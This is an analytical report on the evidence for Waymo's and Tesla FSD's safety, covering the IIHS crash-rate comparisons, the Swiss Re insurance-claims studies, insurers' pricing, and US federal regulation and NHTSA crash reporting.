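| San Francisco | 16.03 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.17 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.56 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Combining the cities could distort the result, because human drivers and Waymos split their miles differently among them. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles and 10% of Waymo's, while San Francisco, where the human crash rate is lowest, accounts for 12% and 32%. A fairer benchmark weights each city's human crash rate by the miles Waymo drove there.

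The author calculates a weighted average of (28.20 × 4.63 + 16.03 × 2.40 + 5.17 × 4.01 + 0.56 × 3.48) ÷ 49.96 ≈ 3.84 crashes per million miles.

Against 3.84 instead of 4.06, Waymo's rate of 1.28 is 67% lower instead of 68%. The mix of cities therefore makes almost no difference.

The figure for Austin, which attracted attention as the exception, is based on two crashes. Carscoops mentioned the city in its headline, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

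By this report's calculation, human drivers would have about 1.9 crashes in 0.555 million miles (0.555 × 3.48 crashes per million miles). Waymo had two. The 95% interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's true crash rate in Austin could have been anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high.

With one fewer crash, the result would have been "48% lower" instead of "3% higher". Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark for human drivers.

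The San Francisco result deserves more weight because it is based on 25 crashes. The interval is roughly 4% to 58% lower than for human drivers, so Waymo's advantage is probably real but could be small. The mileage estimate for human drivers may partly explain why the advantage isn't larger. The federal estimate for the San Francisco area jumped from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may be an error or a change in reporting. If the mileage had stayed at 8.2 billion, Waymo's advantage would have been about 41%. The area they used for human drivers probably matters more than the mileage.

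### How much depends on the coders' judgment

The researchers describe the subjective coding as perhaps the study's main limitation. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the final sample, and the coders dismissed 308 of them as too minor to report. The study's figures can be used to estimate roughly how different coding decisions would have changed the result.

| Which Waymo crashes count | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
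|---|---|---|---|
| Only those coded "yes" | 25 | 0.50 | −88% |
| Those coded "yes" or "maybe", as in the study | 64 | 1.28 | −68% |
| Those with police involvement (estimate) | about 83 | 1.66 | −59% |
| All of them | 372 | 7.45 | +83% |

Without the coding, every Waymo scrape would be compared with only police-reported human crashes, and Waymo's crash rate would be almost twice the human rate. With the coding, Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the coders were wrong about 139 (45%) of the 308 crashes they dismissed.

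The estimate in the third row comes from the researchers' own check for signs in the reports that police had been involved. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes coded "yes", 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of those they had dismissed. Their conclusion that the method was conservative doesn't follow from the fact that some of the crashes they counted had no police involvement, because they also dismissed about 92 crashes that did. Across all companies, roughly 180 crashes had police involvement, more than the 159 that the researchers counted. Still, police may turn up at a minor bump because there is no driver to swap details with, and their presence does not mean that they filed a report. Even if every such crash counted, Waymo's rate would be well below the human one.

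The injury result depends less on the coders' judgment. Across all companies, they dismissed 40 crashes with a reported injury or an unknown injury status. If all 40 had been injury crashes involving a driverless Waymo, and the seven Waymo crashes of unknown severity had also injured someone, Waymo would have had 61 injury crashes instead of 14. Its rate would still have been 18% below the human rate.

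### Different roads, empty cars and too few miles to measure deaths

Waymo served only part of each urban area. In the Bay Area it operated roughly within San Francisco, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other nearby places. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, although the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo also had more of its crashes in the dark (41%, compared with 27% for human drivers). Nobody has the mileage by speed limit or time of day that would show whether these differences helped or hurt Waymo in the comparison.

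The study has no evidence on how Waymo's cars perform on freeways, where 22% of the human drivers' crashes took place. Waymo has since started driving on freeways but says its mileage there is still too limited for a comparison. Its cars also had no appreciable experience of snow in the cities studied.

Robotaxis often drive empty, for instance on the way to a customer or a charger. Of the 64 Waymos that crashed, 31 were empty. Empty cars have no occupants to injure, and 81% of their crashes involved only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied Waymos. Part of Waymo's 81% reduction in injury crashes therefore comes from having fewer people on board rather than from better driving.

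Waymo had 21 crashes with an injury or an unknown injury status, 75% below the human rate for the same categories. If the empty cars had been as likely as the occupied ones to have these outcomes, there would have been about 29 such crashes, 66% below the human rate. By this estimate, empty cars explain part of the advantage in injuries but not most of it. Waymo makes a similar argument from airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The reduction in airbag deployments is about the same size as the reduction in injuries.

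Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk is a real benefit to the public, unless robotaxis add to traffic. Waymo replies that the extra traffic would have to be implausibly large to cancel the benefit. At the study's rate ratio, a Waymo would have to drive more than three miles for each human mile it replaced to increase the number of crashes. That seems unlikely even with a lot of empty driving, though congestion is a separate problem.

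The reports for the study period included no fatal crashes involving Level 4 vehicles. This is weak evidence, because at the human rate 50 million miles would bring only about one fatal crash, with roughly a one-in-three chance of none. Waymo's 271 million miles to June 2026 would bring about six. The company counts deaths together with serious injuries and does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too low.

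Using the average human driver as the standard is another issue, because the human crash rate includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues write that a crash rate below that average does not make a driverless car "safe", and that it is equally legitimate to compare the cars with how well a person could drive. Waymo answers that it aims to measure the effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both are right, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi wants to know how the Waymo compares with a professional driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) made that comparison for San Francisco, using ride-hail drivers, but at the time Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to California's regulator and Cruise about three-quarters of a million.

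### Waymo's own studies

Waymo's researchers have published several comparisons in peer-reviewed journals. The researchers use the same federal reports as IIHS but avoid most of the coding by focusing on easily identified crashes, such as those with an injury or an airbag deployment. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, covered 7.1 million driverless miles to October 2023. They found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A second study, in 2025, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and separated crashes into 11 types. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

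Waymo now updates the figures on its website. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, more than five times the mileage in the IIHS study.

| Waymo's results to June 2026 | Compared with human benchmark |
|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | −82% |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | −82% |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | −95% |
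| Injury crashes involving pedestrians | −93% (7 against 93 expected) |
| Injury crashes involving cyclists | −86% (9 against 65 expected) |
| Injury crashes at intersections between vehicles | −96% (15 against 404 expected) |
| Front-to-rear injury crashes | −48% (88 against 169 expected) |

Data from the extra miles resolve some of the questions the IIHS study left open, especially about cyclists. Rear-end crashes again had the smallest reduction, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

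The 95% is the least certain of these figures. It comes from about three Waymo crashes against an expected 58, so a few more crashes would change it noticeably. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and leaves the case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time.

The benchmarks differ from those of IIHS in two important ways. Waymo adjusts its human injury rate upward to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people do not report. It also weights the human rate by where in each city its cars drive, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. Removing the first adjustment shows what the second does:

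| Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's, without the adjustment for unreported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

The two organizations arrive at nearly the same human crash rate for Phoenix and Los Angeles. For San Francisco, Waymo's human rate is more than three times the IIHS rate, probably because Waymo's cars work in the crowded center while the IIHS figure includes the suburbs. If so, the 35% advantage that IIHS found in San Francisco is too low, because it doesn't account for the more difficult streets where Waymo's cars drive. Waymo estimates a 90% reduction in injury crashes in the city. Rejecting both of Waymo's adjustments and using the IIHS rate would still give a reduction of 47%.

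The adjustment for unreported crashes matters more to Waymo's publicity. In September 2026 Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. This estimate is the number of injury crashes the benchmark predicts minus the number Waymo had, assuming at least one injured person in each. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%, and the estimate would fall to about 510 people. Some adjustment is justified because people don't report every injury, but Waymo acknowledges that the national figure may not be accurate for each city.

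Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist, the crash does not count. The company says police records also leave out untouched vehicles, so counting these crashes for Waymo alone would be unfair. That is sensible for a comparison, but neither side's figures measure the trouble a badly placed car causes for others.

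### What "independent" means here

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* and TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) both called the 2026 IIHS research an "independent study". IIHS paid for the work, its staff chose the method, and nothing in the paper suggests that Waymo had a say in the results. But the data came largely from Waymo, which supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions that the coders read. Nearly all of those descriptions contained redactions.

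Waymo's reported mileage is unlikely to be wrong by enough to matter. Its 64 crashes would match the human rate only if its cars had driven about 16 million miles, less than a third of the reported total. The crash descriptions are a more realistic concern, since a company can make a collision sound milder than it was. Federal penalties and possible complaints from other people involved in a crash discourage this, but they have not always been enough to ensure full reporting. NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise in 2024 because the company had failed to report fully on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. There is no evidence that Waymo has done anything similar.

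IIHS and Waymo have also worked together on how to do such studies. In January 2024 researchers from both attended a two-day meeting that produced the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist, described in IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024). *RAVE Checklist*, by Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, was published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Four of the 15 authors worked for Waymo, two for Cruise and one for Torc Robotics, another developer. Two came from IIHS, one of whom was lead author on the 2026 study, and one each from the insurers Swiss Re and If. The others were at universities and a German accident research firm.

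Under the checklist, researchers should define crashes the same way for both groups and match places, road types and driving conditions as far as they can. They should also report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, which can mislead. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, but the same 250,000-mile gain from 750,000 to a million cuts it by only a quarter.

These are ordinary principles of good research, and none of them obviously favors Waymo. The IIHS study does not follow Waymo's approach to matching locations, and in San Francisco this made Waymo look worse. But employees of Waymo, which has the best published record, were among the people who developed the standard for judging driverless cars, and two of the 2026 study's three authors helped them write it. The study is therefore not an outside check on the method.

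Waymo's website also quotes David Zuby, IIHS's chief research officer and a co-author of the 2020 estimate, under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". He says that the company's openness "will not only support independent research but foster public trust". Zuby was praising the release of data rather than the safety of the cars, but the placement lends Waymo some of the institute's authority. Calling IIHS a partner also makes it harder to call its study independent. The study is probably best described as an outside analysis of data that Waymo supplied. It deserves more weight than the company's own studies but is not fully separate from them as evidence. Studies of insurance claims provide a further check, because other motorists and their insurers have a financial reason to bring claims that a company might prefer to play down.

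### Criticism, and the missing companies

Some of the press was unconvinced. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, wrote that data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes. IIHS made the same complaint. The researchers call their method "unsustainable" because three people can't keep reading every crash description as fleets grow, and the institute has asked NHTSA to require standardized mileage reports.

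*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that reports collected to enforce rules are a poor basis for judging safety. It says that knowing the mileage helps but does not make up for a poor match between the groups being compared. This applies to the 2026 study, whose human drivers covered a wider area than the Waymos. In the one city where the difference seems large, however, it probably biased the comparison against Waymo.

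The bigger gap is the lack of mileage data from other companies. Cruise had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, almost all in 2023, before it took its cars off the road. T-bone crashes made up 29% of Cruise's crashes and 17% of Waymo's, and the coders considered Cruise's cars the main contributor somewhat more often. But without mileage, nobody can tell from these data whether Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's or than human drivers. The same is true of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, which had 10 police-reportable crashes, mostly or entirely with someone supervising.

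*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it can include every company that files reports, whether or not it publishes its mileage. The drawback is that a company could have an ordinary mix of crashes but ten times the usual crash rate. A company with a worse record than Waymo's would have little reason to publish its mileage voluntarily.

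## Insurance claims as evidence: Swiss Re's Waymo studies and insurers' prices

Police reports and companies' crash reports include a crash only if somebody decides it is worth reporting. People usually have a stronger motive to file an insurance claim, because they want money. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims, and both found bigger reductions than the 68% in the IIHS crash study. Some insurers have also begun to charge less for miles driven with automation on, but low prices are much weaker evidence of low risk than a low number of claims.

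### What a liability claim records

A liability claim is a request for payment from the party the claimant holds responsible for damage or an injury. After a collision, a claims adjuster decides each party's share of the responsibility. In *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2023) counted claims that had ended in a payment or probably would, and treated each as a sign that the policyholder had at least partly caused the crash. If a speeding driver hits a stationary Waymo, the crash can count against Waymo in the IIHS study, but Waymo should not have to pay a claim.

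Claims show how often a car's own driving harms other people. They leave out crashes that damage only the car, and crashes that somebody else caused but a more alert driver might have avoided. But they include many crashes that police never hear about, and researchers don't have to guess what a "reasonable person" would have reported.

Claims have their own problems, starting with delay. An injured person in California or Arizona generally has two years to sue, so a recent crash may not have produced a claim yet. Di Lillo and colleagues counted Waymo's claims up to August 1, 2023, the day their mileage data ended. Their claims for human drivers dated from 2016 to 2021, so those had more time to arrive. The researchers argue that late claims are less likely for Waymo because it detects collisions promptly. But Waymo can detect a collision and still not know whether the other driver will claim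 for a sore neck six months later.

A payment is also an imperfect sign of fault. Waymo might pay for minor damage it didn't cause to avoid a dispute, which would raise its claim count. It might also use its cars' video to defeat claims that a human driver, with only their own word as evidence, would have lost. It would then pay fewer claims than human drivers even if it caused just as many crashes. But people may be more willing to pursue a company owned by Google's parent than another motorist. Nobody has measured the net effect.

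The rules on fault also vary by state. A driver who was more than half to blame can still recover part of the loss in California and Arizona, but nothing in Texas. In no-fault states such as New York, injured people first claim from their own insurer. These differences matter little when researchers compare Waymo with human drivers in the same city, but they mean a claim rate from Phoenix would not apply in New York.

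### The first 3.8 million miles

To build a human benchmark, Di Lillo and colleagues started with Swiss Re's data on more than 600,000 liability claims from 125 billion miles of driving. They kept only the cars whose owners lived in the zip codes where Waymo operated in San Francisco and the Phoenix area. They averaged the claim rates for the two areas, weighted by Waymo's mileage in each.

Insurers record how long they covered a car, not how far it went, so the researchers had to estimate the miles. If 100 cars produce four claims in a year, the rate is 3.3 claims per million miles if each car covers 12,000 miles, but 5.0 if each covers 8,000. The researchers used state averages for annual mileage instead of city averages. The state averages were higher, so they gave human drivers a lower claim rate.

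| Who was driving | Miles (millions) | Property damage claims per million miles | Human benchmark | Bodily injury claims per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's system alone | 3.9 | 0.78 | 3.26 | 0 | 1.11 |
| Waymo's system, with a trained person supervising | 35.2 | 0.17 | 3.17 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| A trained person, with the system off | 14.4 | 2.22 | 3.34 | 0.55 | 1.01 |

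The driverless cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than the benchmark and no injury claims, but these results come from very few events. The property damage rate of 0.78 is based on three claims, where human drivers would have had about 13, and the confidence interval for the reduction runs from 30% to 95%. Human drivers would have had about four injury claims over the same distance. If Waymo's true injury claim rate were the same as theirs, it would have had roughly a 1.4% chance of having none.

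The 35 million supervised miles are, as the paper says, "more statistically robust", but they reflect the combined performance of the system and its supervisor. The property damage rate was more than four times higher without a supervisor, which suggests that the supervisors prevented some crashes. But the difference could also be due to chance, since there were only nine property damage claims across both groups, or to driving in different places and years.

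Critics of the usual comparison want driverless cars compared with a careful person instead of the average one. Scanlon and colleagues describe the researcher Goodall's attempt to calculate the crash rate of a "model driver", who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Waymo's staff, who drove its cars by hand under strict safety guidelines, are a real group of such drivers. They had 34% fewer property damage claims than ordinary drivers. The driverless cars' rate was about 65% below the staff's, but this estimate is based on three claims against the staff's 32, and the interval around it just includes no difference.

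### Is the human benchmark fair?

Swiss Re's data show where a car's owner lives but not where the car crashed. A San Franciscan's claim counts toward the city's benchmark even if the crash happened in Sacramento, and a visitor's crash in San Francisco does not count. Di Lillo and colleagues expect this to make little difference, because most claims arise close to home.

The human drivers also used freeways, which Waymo's cars largely did not. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile, so including them probably makes the benchmark too low. The researchers also weighted the two cities by Waymo's mileage but not the districts within them, which probably lowers the benchmark too. According to Scanlon and colleagues, another study found that after Waymo's commercial launch in San Francisco, its cars drove in places where the typical human crash rate was over 30% above the county average.

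Most of these choices make Waymo look worse than it should. The main exception is the age of the human drivers' cars, many of which lacked automatic emergency braking and similar features. The second study dealt with this.

### The larger study

In December 2024 Swiss Re and Waymo extended the comparison to 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The new benchmark used more than 500,000 claims and over 200 billion miles, according to Waymo (2024). The researchers also compared Waymo with recent cars with driver assistance.

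| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Compared with all cars | Compared with recent cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | −88% | −86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | −92% | −90% |

The reductions compared with all cars could be from 78% to 95% for property damage and from 72% to 99% for injuries, by a rough calculation that allows for chance in Waymo's counts. Both injury claims were still open when Waymo published the results.

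The last two columns imply that recent cars had roughly 15% to 20% fewer claims per mile than the average car, though some of that difference may be due to the people who buy new cars. Waymo's advantage over recent cars is nearly as large as its advantage over the average car.

IIHS found a smaller reduction, 68%, but it also counted crashes that other drivers caused. Its coders thought Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 crashes. Human drivers would have had about 203 crashes of all kinds over the same distance. If they were the main contributor in half of those, Waymo's 10 would compare with about 100, a reduction of 90%. The two methods therefore give similar results for how often Waymo causes crashes. Because the studies cover some of the same cars, cities and months, this is more a check on the method than a second body of evidence.

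No later claims study seems to have appeared. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on setting premiums for driverless cars, still relies on the two Swiss Re studies. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than ten times the distance in the larger study. Human drivers would have had about 840 property damage claims and 280 injury claims over that distance. An update would provide much stronger evidence about injuries than a study with only two injury claims.

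### Who wrote the studies and who can check them

Three of the first study's six authors worked for Swiss Re and three for Waymo. The companies had been partners since 2022 and appear to have funded the study themselves by using their own staff, since the paper lists no outside funder. Waymo (2023) described the study as "research led by Swiss Re". The journal *Heliyon* published a peer-reviewed version in July 2024.

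Outsiders can check the studies' method but not the insurance claims they use. Since late 2024 Waymo has let anyone download its mileage by small map area, along with the type of each crash, how badly people were hurt and whether an airbag deployed. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, do not list insurance claims among these data. They recommend both peer review and data access for independent researchers. The first claims study was peer reviewed but does not provide that access.

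The law doesn't guarantee that an outside insurer will hold the claims records. In *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, a report for Connecticut's legislature, Smith (2026) found that 38 states have specific rules on liability cover for automated vehicles. Many of these states let a company insure itself or post a bond. A company that insures itself handles its own claims, so its claims data are no more independent than its crash reports.

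Swiss Re's interests also differ from those of IIHS. A reinsurer that underestimates the risk of driverless cars will lose money on them, so Swiss Re has a strong reason to get the numbers right for its own use. But it also wants customers, and a flattering study is good publicity for both Swiss Re and Waymo. IIHS sells nothing to Waymo. Few of the insurers that fund IIHS would gain from making one robotaxi company look good, and some could lose business if robotaxis replaced private cars.

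The same mix of roles is now appearing in Europe. In September 2026, Waymo agreed to work with Allianz Partners, part of the German insurer Allianz, before starting its service in Germany. *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) reports that the deal covers fleet and liability insurance, claims handling, vehicle recovery and safety research. Allianz would therefore sell Waymo insurance, decide claims against it and study its safety.

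This is a good reason to ask for the claims data, but it is not evidence that the Swiss Re results are wrong. The choices of method that outsiders can examine mostly favored human drivers, and IIHS's crash data point the same way as Swiss Re's results.

### Half price for Tesla's automated miles

An insurer that sets its prices too low loses money, so a discount for automated driving might seem more convincing than a press release. The best-known example is from the American insurer Lemonade. In January 2026 it announced that it would cut its per-mile rate by about 50% whenever a customer used Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). The offer began in Arizona and expanded to Oregon in February and Indiana in June.

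Despite its name, FSD is partial automation, which IIHS's president has called a "convenience feature". Lemonade tells customers that FSD is "twice as safe".

The discount is smaller than it sounds because customers also pay a base rate. For example, at a hypothetical base rate of $40 a month and a charge of 5 cents a mile, a customer who drives 1,000 miles by hand would pay $90. Using FSD for half of those miles would lower the bill to $77.50, a saving of 14%.

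Tesla supplies the data through a link that lets Lemonade distinguish FSD miles from human-driven ones, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Slashdot's *US Insurer 'Lemonade' Cuts Rates 50% for Drivers Using Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'*. IIHS lacked this information when it studied partial automation. But Lemonade has not published the crash counts or the comparison group behind the "twice as safe" claim, and Tesla's statistics are in dispute. In June 2026, citing a Reuters investigation, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA that Tesla appeared to have used "misleading and incomplete safety statistics" to promote FSD.

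### Why a discount can be right and still prove little

An insurer only needs to predict which miles will lead to lower claims, not why. Road type made Autopilot look safer in Tesla's figures, and it could do the same for FSD. Suppose that owners do 80% of their FSD miles on interstates and only 10% of their other miles there. If crash rates are 68% lower on interstates, the FSD miles would have 51% fewer crashes even if the system had no effect. An insurer could fairly charge half price for those miles, but it would be wrong to conclude that FSD made driving twice as safe.

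The customers may differ as well. Lemonade requires a Tesla with the Hardware 4 computer or a later one, which excludes older cars. People who let an insurer track every mile may be more careful than those who refuse. Many large insurers already use telematics (driving data sent from the car or a phone) to set prices for people who drive entirely by hand. A discount that comes with telematics may therefore reflect the driver's habits, or the insurer's better information about them.

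Marketing may also affect the price. Car Dealership Guy (2025) reported that in October 2025, before the product existed, Lemonade's president, Shai Wininger, was pitching almost-free insurance for FSD miles to Tesla owners on X. A growing insurer may accept thin profits to win customers like these. Premiums also have to cover costs other than claims. If 70 cents of each premium dollar pays for claims, halving the claims would justify a discount of only 35%, unless the base rate already covers the other costs.

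Tesla's own insurance arm offers a much smaller discount. According to Electrek, it takes at most 10% off certain coverages for drivers who use FSD for at least half of their miles. If FSD halved the risk, those drivers would be at least 25% cheaper to insure. The small discount is notable because Tesla has the most data on FSD and a strong incentive to promote it. However, Tesla also bases prices on driving behavior and may reward good FSD users in other ways.

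An earlier discount shows that insurers can base prices on poor evidence. In 2017 Root, an insurance startup in Ohio, began charging less for Teslas with Autopilot, Fortune (2017) reported. The discount followed NHTSA's finding that Teslas' crash rate had dropped by almost 40% once Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, became available. Quality Control Systems, a consulting firm, later obtained the data and found that most of the cars had incomplete mileage records, and that the crash rate had risen among the cars with complete records.

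Lemonade's discount will become better evidence once the company has paid claims for a few years, especially if it publishes claim rates with FSD on and off.

### What insurers still want to know

Most insurers have not followed Lemonade. In July 2026 the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), whose members include many insurers owned by their policyholders, said that insurers still needed "credible claims data". Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that before insurers could price automated miles differently, NAMIC wanted figures on the frequency, size and causes of losses and on repair costs.

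The Swiss Re studies cover the first of these for one company in four cities and offer some evidence on the third. They count claims without reporting how much anyone paid. NAMIC's position is therefore compatible with Waymo's good record, and even more so with doubts about FSD. The position also suits insurers, who want access to carmakers' data. In 2025 NAMIC complained that there is no clear legal framework for who owns the data from automated vehicles or who may use it.

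Insurers have long set prices by the driver's age, record and habits, which don't measure the risk of a car that drives itself. In *Insuring Autonomy* (2026), written for state legislators, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association described the change in pricing as "assessing risk of systems rather than drivers". Without a long claims history, actuaries can start from human drivers' crashes and subtract those that automation should prevent. Speakers at a Casualty Actuarial Society event estimated a 45% reduction in driver-related crashes, using much the same reasoning as the IIHS did in 2020 when it estimated a third.

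The size of payments may turn out to be the hardest part. *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (Insurance Business, October 2026) reported an underwriter's warning that fewer injuries might not reduce robotaxi companies' losses in American courts. A "nuclear verdict" is an exceptionally large jury award, usually of more than $10 million. If the average injury claim cost $30,000, the 26 claims that Swiss Re expected from human drivers would cost $780,000, and Waymo's two would cost $60,000. A single $10 million verdict against Waymo would be almost 14 times that $720,000 saving, so a robotaxi could injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still cost more to insure.

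## How the evidence is used in American law-making

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. NHTSA sets safety standards that new cars must meet, while each state decides who may drive, what insurance they must carry and who pays after a crash. A driverless car does not fit this division, because the vehicle is also the driver. Members of Congress have spent much of 2026 arguing over how to redraw it, and witnesses have used insurers' research to support their case. That research helps show whether particular cars are safe. It is less useful for deciding how far a state or city may still restrict driverless cars, the question that has divided Congress most.

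### Why preemption is the central quarrel

Preemption is a federal law's power to override state law on the same matter. It already applies to vehicle standards, so a state can't set a brake standard that conflicts with NHTSA's. This rarely causes trouble with human drivers, because a brake standard applies to the car and a law about stopping for school buses applies to the person. For a driverless car, the school bus law is also a requirement for the software, so both the federal government and the states have grounds to regulate it.

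The case for a single national rule is stronger if automated cars are safer than human drivers, because a state that kept them out would have more crashes than necessary. But a rule that preempted state law would cover every company that qualified, including those whose crash rates nobody can calculate. Waymo's record, though a good reason to let Waymo operate, is a much weaker reason to stop states from restricting its competitors.

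### What IIHS has asked for

IIHS says it does not lobby, but it petitions NHTSA, comments on federal rules and testifies before Congress. Its fullest complaint about automation came in May 2024, in *On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do* (Kidd, 2024). Kidd, a senior researcher at IIHS, wrote that nobody knew whether partial automation or driverless fleets were safe, and blamed NHTSA for much of the ignorance.

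Some of his complaints were old. In 2016 IIHS had warned the agency that drivers would confuse partial automation with something more capable, and recommended that carmakers restrict each system to the roads and conditions it was designed for. In 2017 Kidd asked for a national database of vehicles with partial automation that researchers could match to crash records and insurance claims. Without one, Cicchino had to get lists of equipped cars from the manufacturers, which helps explain why her study covered only Nissan and BMW.

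The crash reports that NHTSA began collecting in 2021 still lack important information. Kidd found that companies had redacted more than 80% of the descriptions of crashes involving partial automation as confidential business information. For nearly a quarter of crashes involving more highly automated vehicles, they gave the same reason for not reporting whether the car was within its operational design domain, the places and conditions it was built to handle. That information matters because a crash outside the domain may mean that the car failed to detect a situation it wasn't built to handle.

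Kidd also thought it "unimaginable" that a company could deploy driverless cars without having to show that they brake for children, an ability IIHS tests in ordinary new cars. He said that NHTSA's inaction had made IIHS a "de facto regulator" through its ratings of partial automation, but that IIHS could not compel anyone to act.

The institute's president made a similar argument to a House subcommittee in June 2025. Harkey (2025) testified that NHTSA was "failing to meet the moment", and spoke mostly about older technology. IIHS had petitioned the agency in 2013 and 2023 to require antilock brakes on motorcycles, and had received no reply to either petition. NHTSA had also missed Congress's 2024 deadline for a rule on drunk-driving prevention technology, which IIHS estimates could save nearly 11,000 lives a year.

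Harkey gave automation one paragraph. He said that the lack of regulation left many drivers of partially automated cars "in the dark" about what their cars could do, and he asked for active oversight. He did not propose a particular rule for driverless cars. His order of priorities is defensible because antilock brakes and alcohol detection address large, well-measured causes of death, while driverless cars still cover a tiny share of American miles.

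### Twelve requests about crash reports

The institute's most detailed requests came from its attempt to use the federal data. In April 2026, three months before it published the Waymo study, IIHS (2026) commented on NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO) on crash reporting. It made 12 recommendations, most of which correspond to a difficulty its researchers had met. The main ones were:

| Request | Difficulty behind it |
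|---|---|
| Monthly mileage for every fleet, by location | Without mileage, researchers can't calculate a crash rate for companies such as Cruise or Zoox |
| One up-to-date record for each crash | Duplicate reports of the same crash often contained different information |
| No fully redacted descriptions, and clear limits on other redactions | The researchers relied on the descriptions to judge severity; companies removed even road names, which other federal databases include |
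| Codes for the type of damage | "Minor damage" sometimes meant a scratched bumper and sometimes apparently a broken rear windshield |
| The injury scale that police use, known as KABCO | The SGO's categories look similar, but may not follow the same definitions |
| The exact level of automation in use just before impact | The SGO covers any use in the previous 30 seconds and groups Levels 3 to 5 together |
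| Standard codes for the type of crash | Researchers otherwise have to work it out from each description |

The request for mileage by location is the most important, since a national total could badly mislead. Suppose a new company reports three police-reportable crashes per million miles. Its crash rate would be 35% lower than that of human drivers in the IIHS study if it drove only in Phoenix, but 25% higher if it drove only in San Francisco.

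IIHS suggested judging the data by whether a researcher could download the latest file, run a program and get usable results. But its own researchers had to read the descriptions one by one, and they set most of the crashes aside as too mild to compare with police records.

The institute therefore wanted NHTSA to raise the threshold for a full report, which would also reduce the companies' paperwork. But the SGO exists to find defects, and a higher threshold could miss some. A car that keeps scraping the same kind of curb may have a fault that will later cause something worse. IIHS suggested a shorter form for minor crashes so that investigators would still hear of them. That seems a sensible compromise, provided the short form describes what the car did.

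All 12 requests concern better measurement. None of them includes a position on preemption, and neither do the statements by Kidd and Harkey, although IIHS praised the SGO for sparing researchers "needless state-by-state variation" in the data.

### The SELF DRIVE Act

The main federal bill on driverless cars is the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390). Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, wrote the draft that a House subcommittee discussed on January 13. They had introduced similar bills in 2017, 2020 and 2021, and none had passed, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

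The draft would require each manufacturer to prepare a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that its automated driving system is safe. The manufacturer would certify the case itself. People who read the draft disagreed about whether the manufacturer would then submit the case to NHTSA. Smart Cities Dive reported that it would. Michael Brooks, head of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, compared the case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in" (Brooks, 2026). He told the subcommittee that the manufacturer could keep the case unless the government demanded it.

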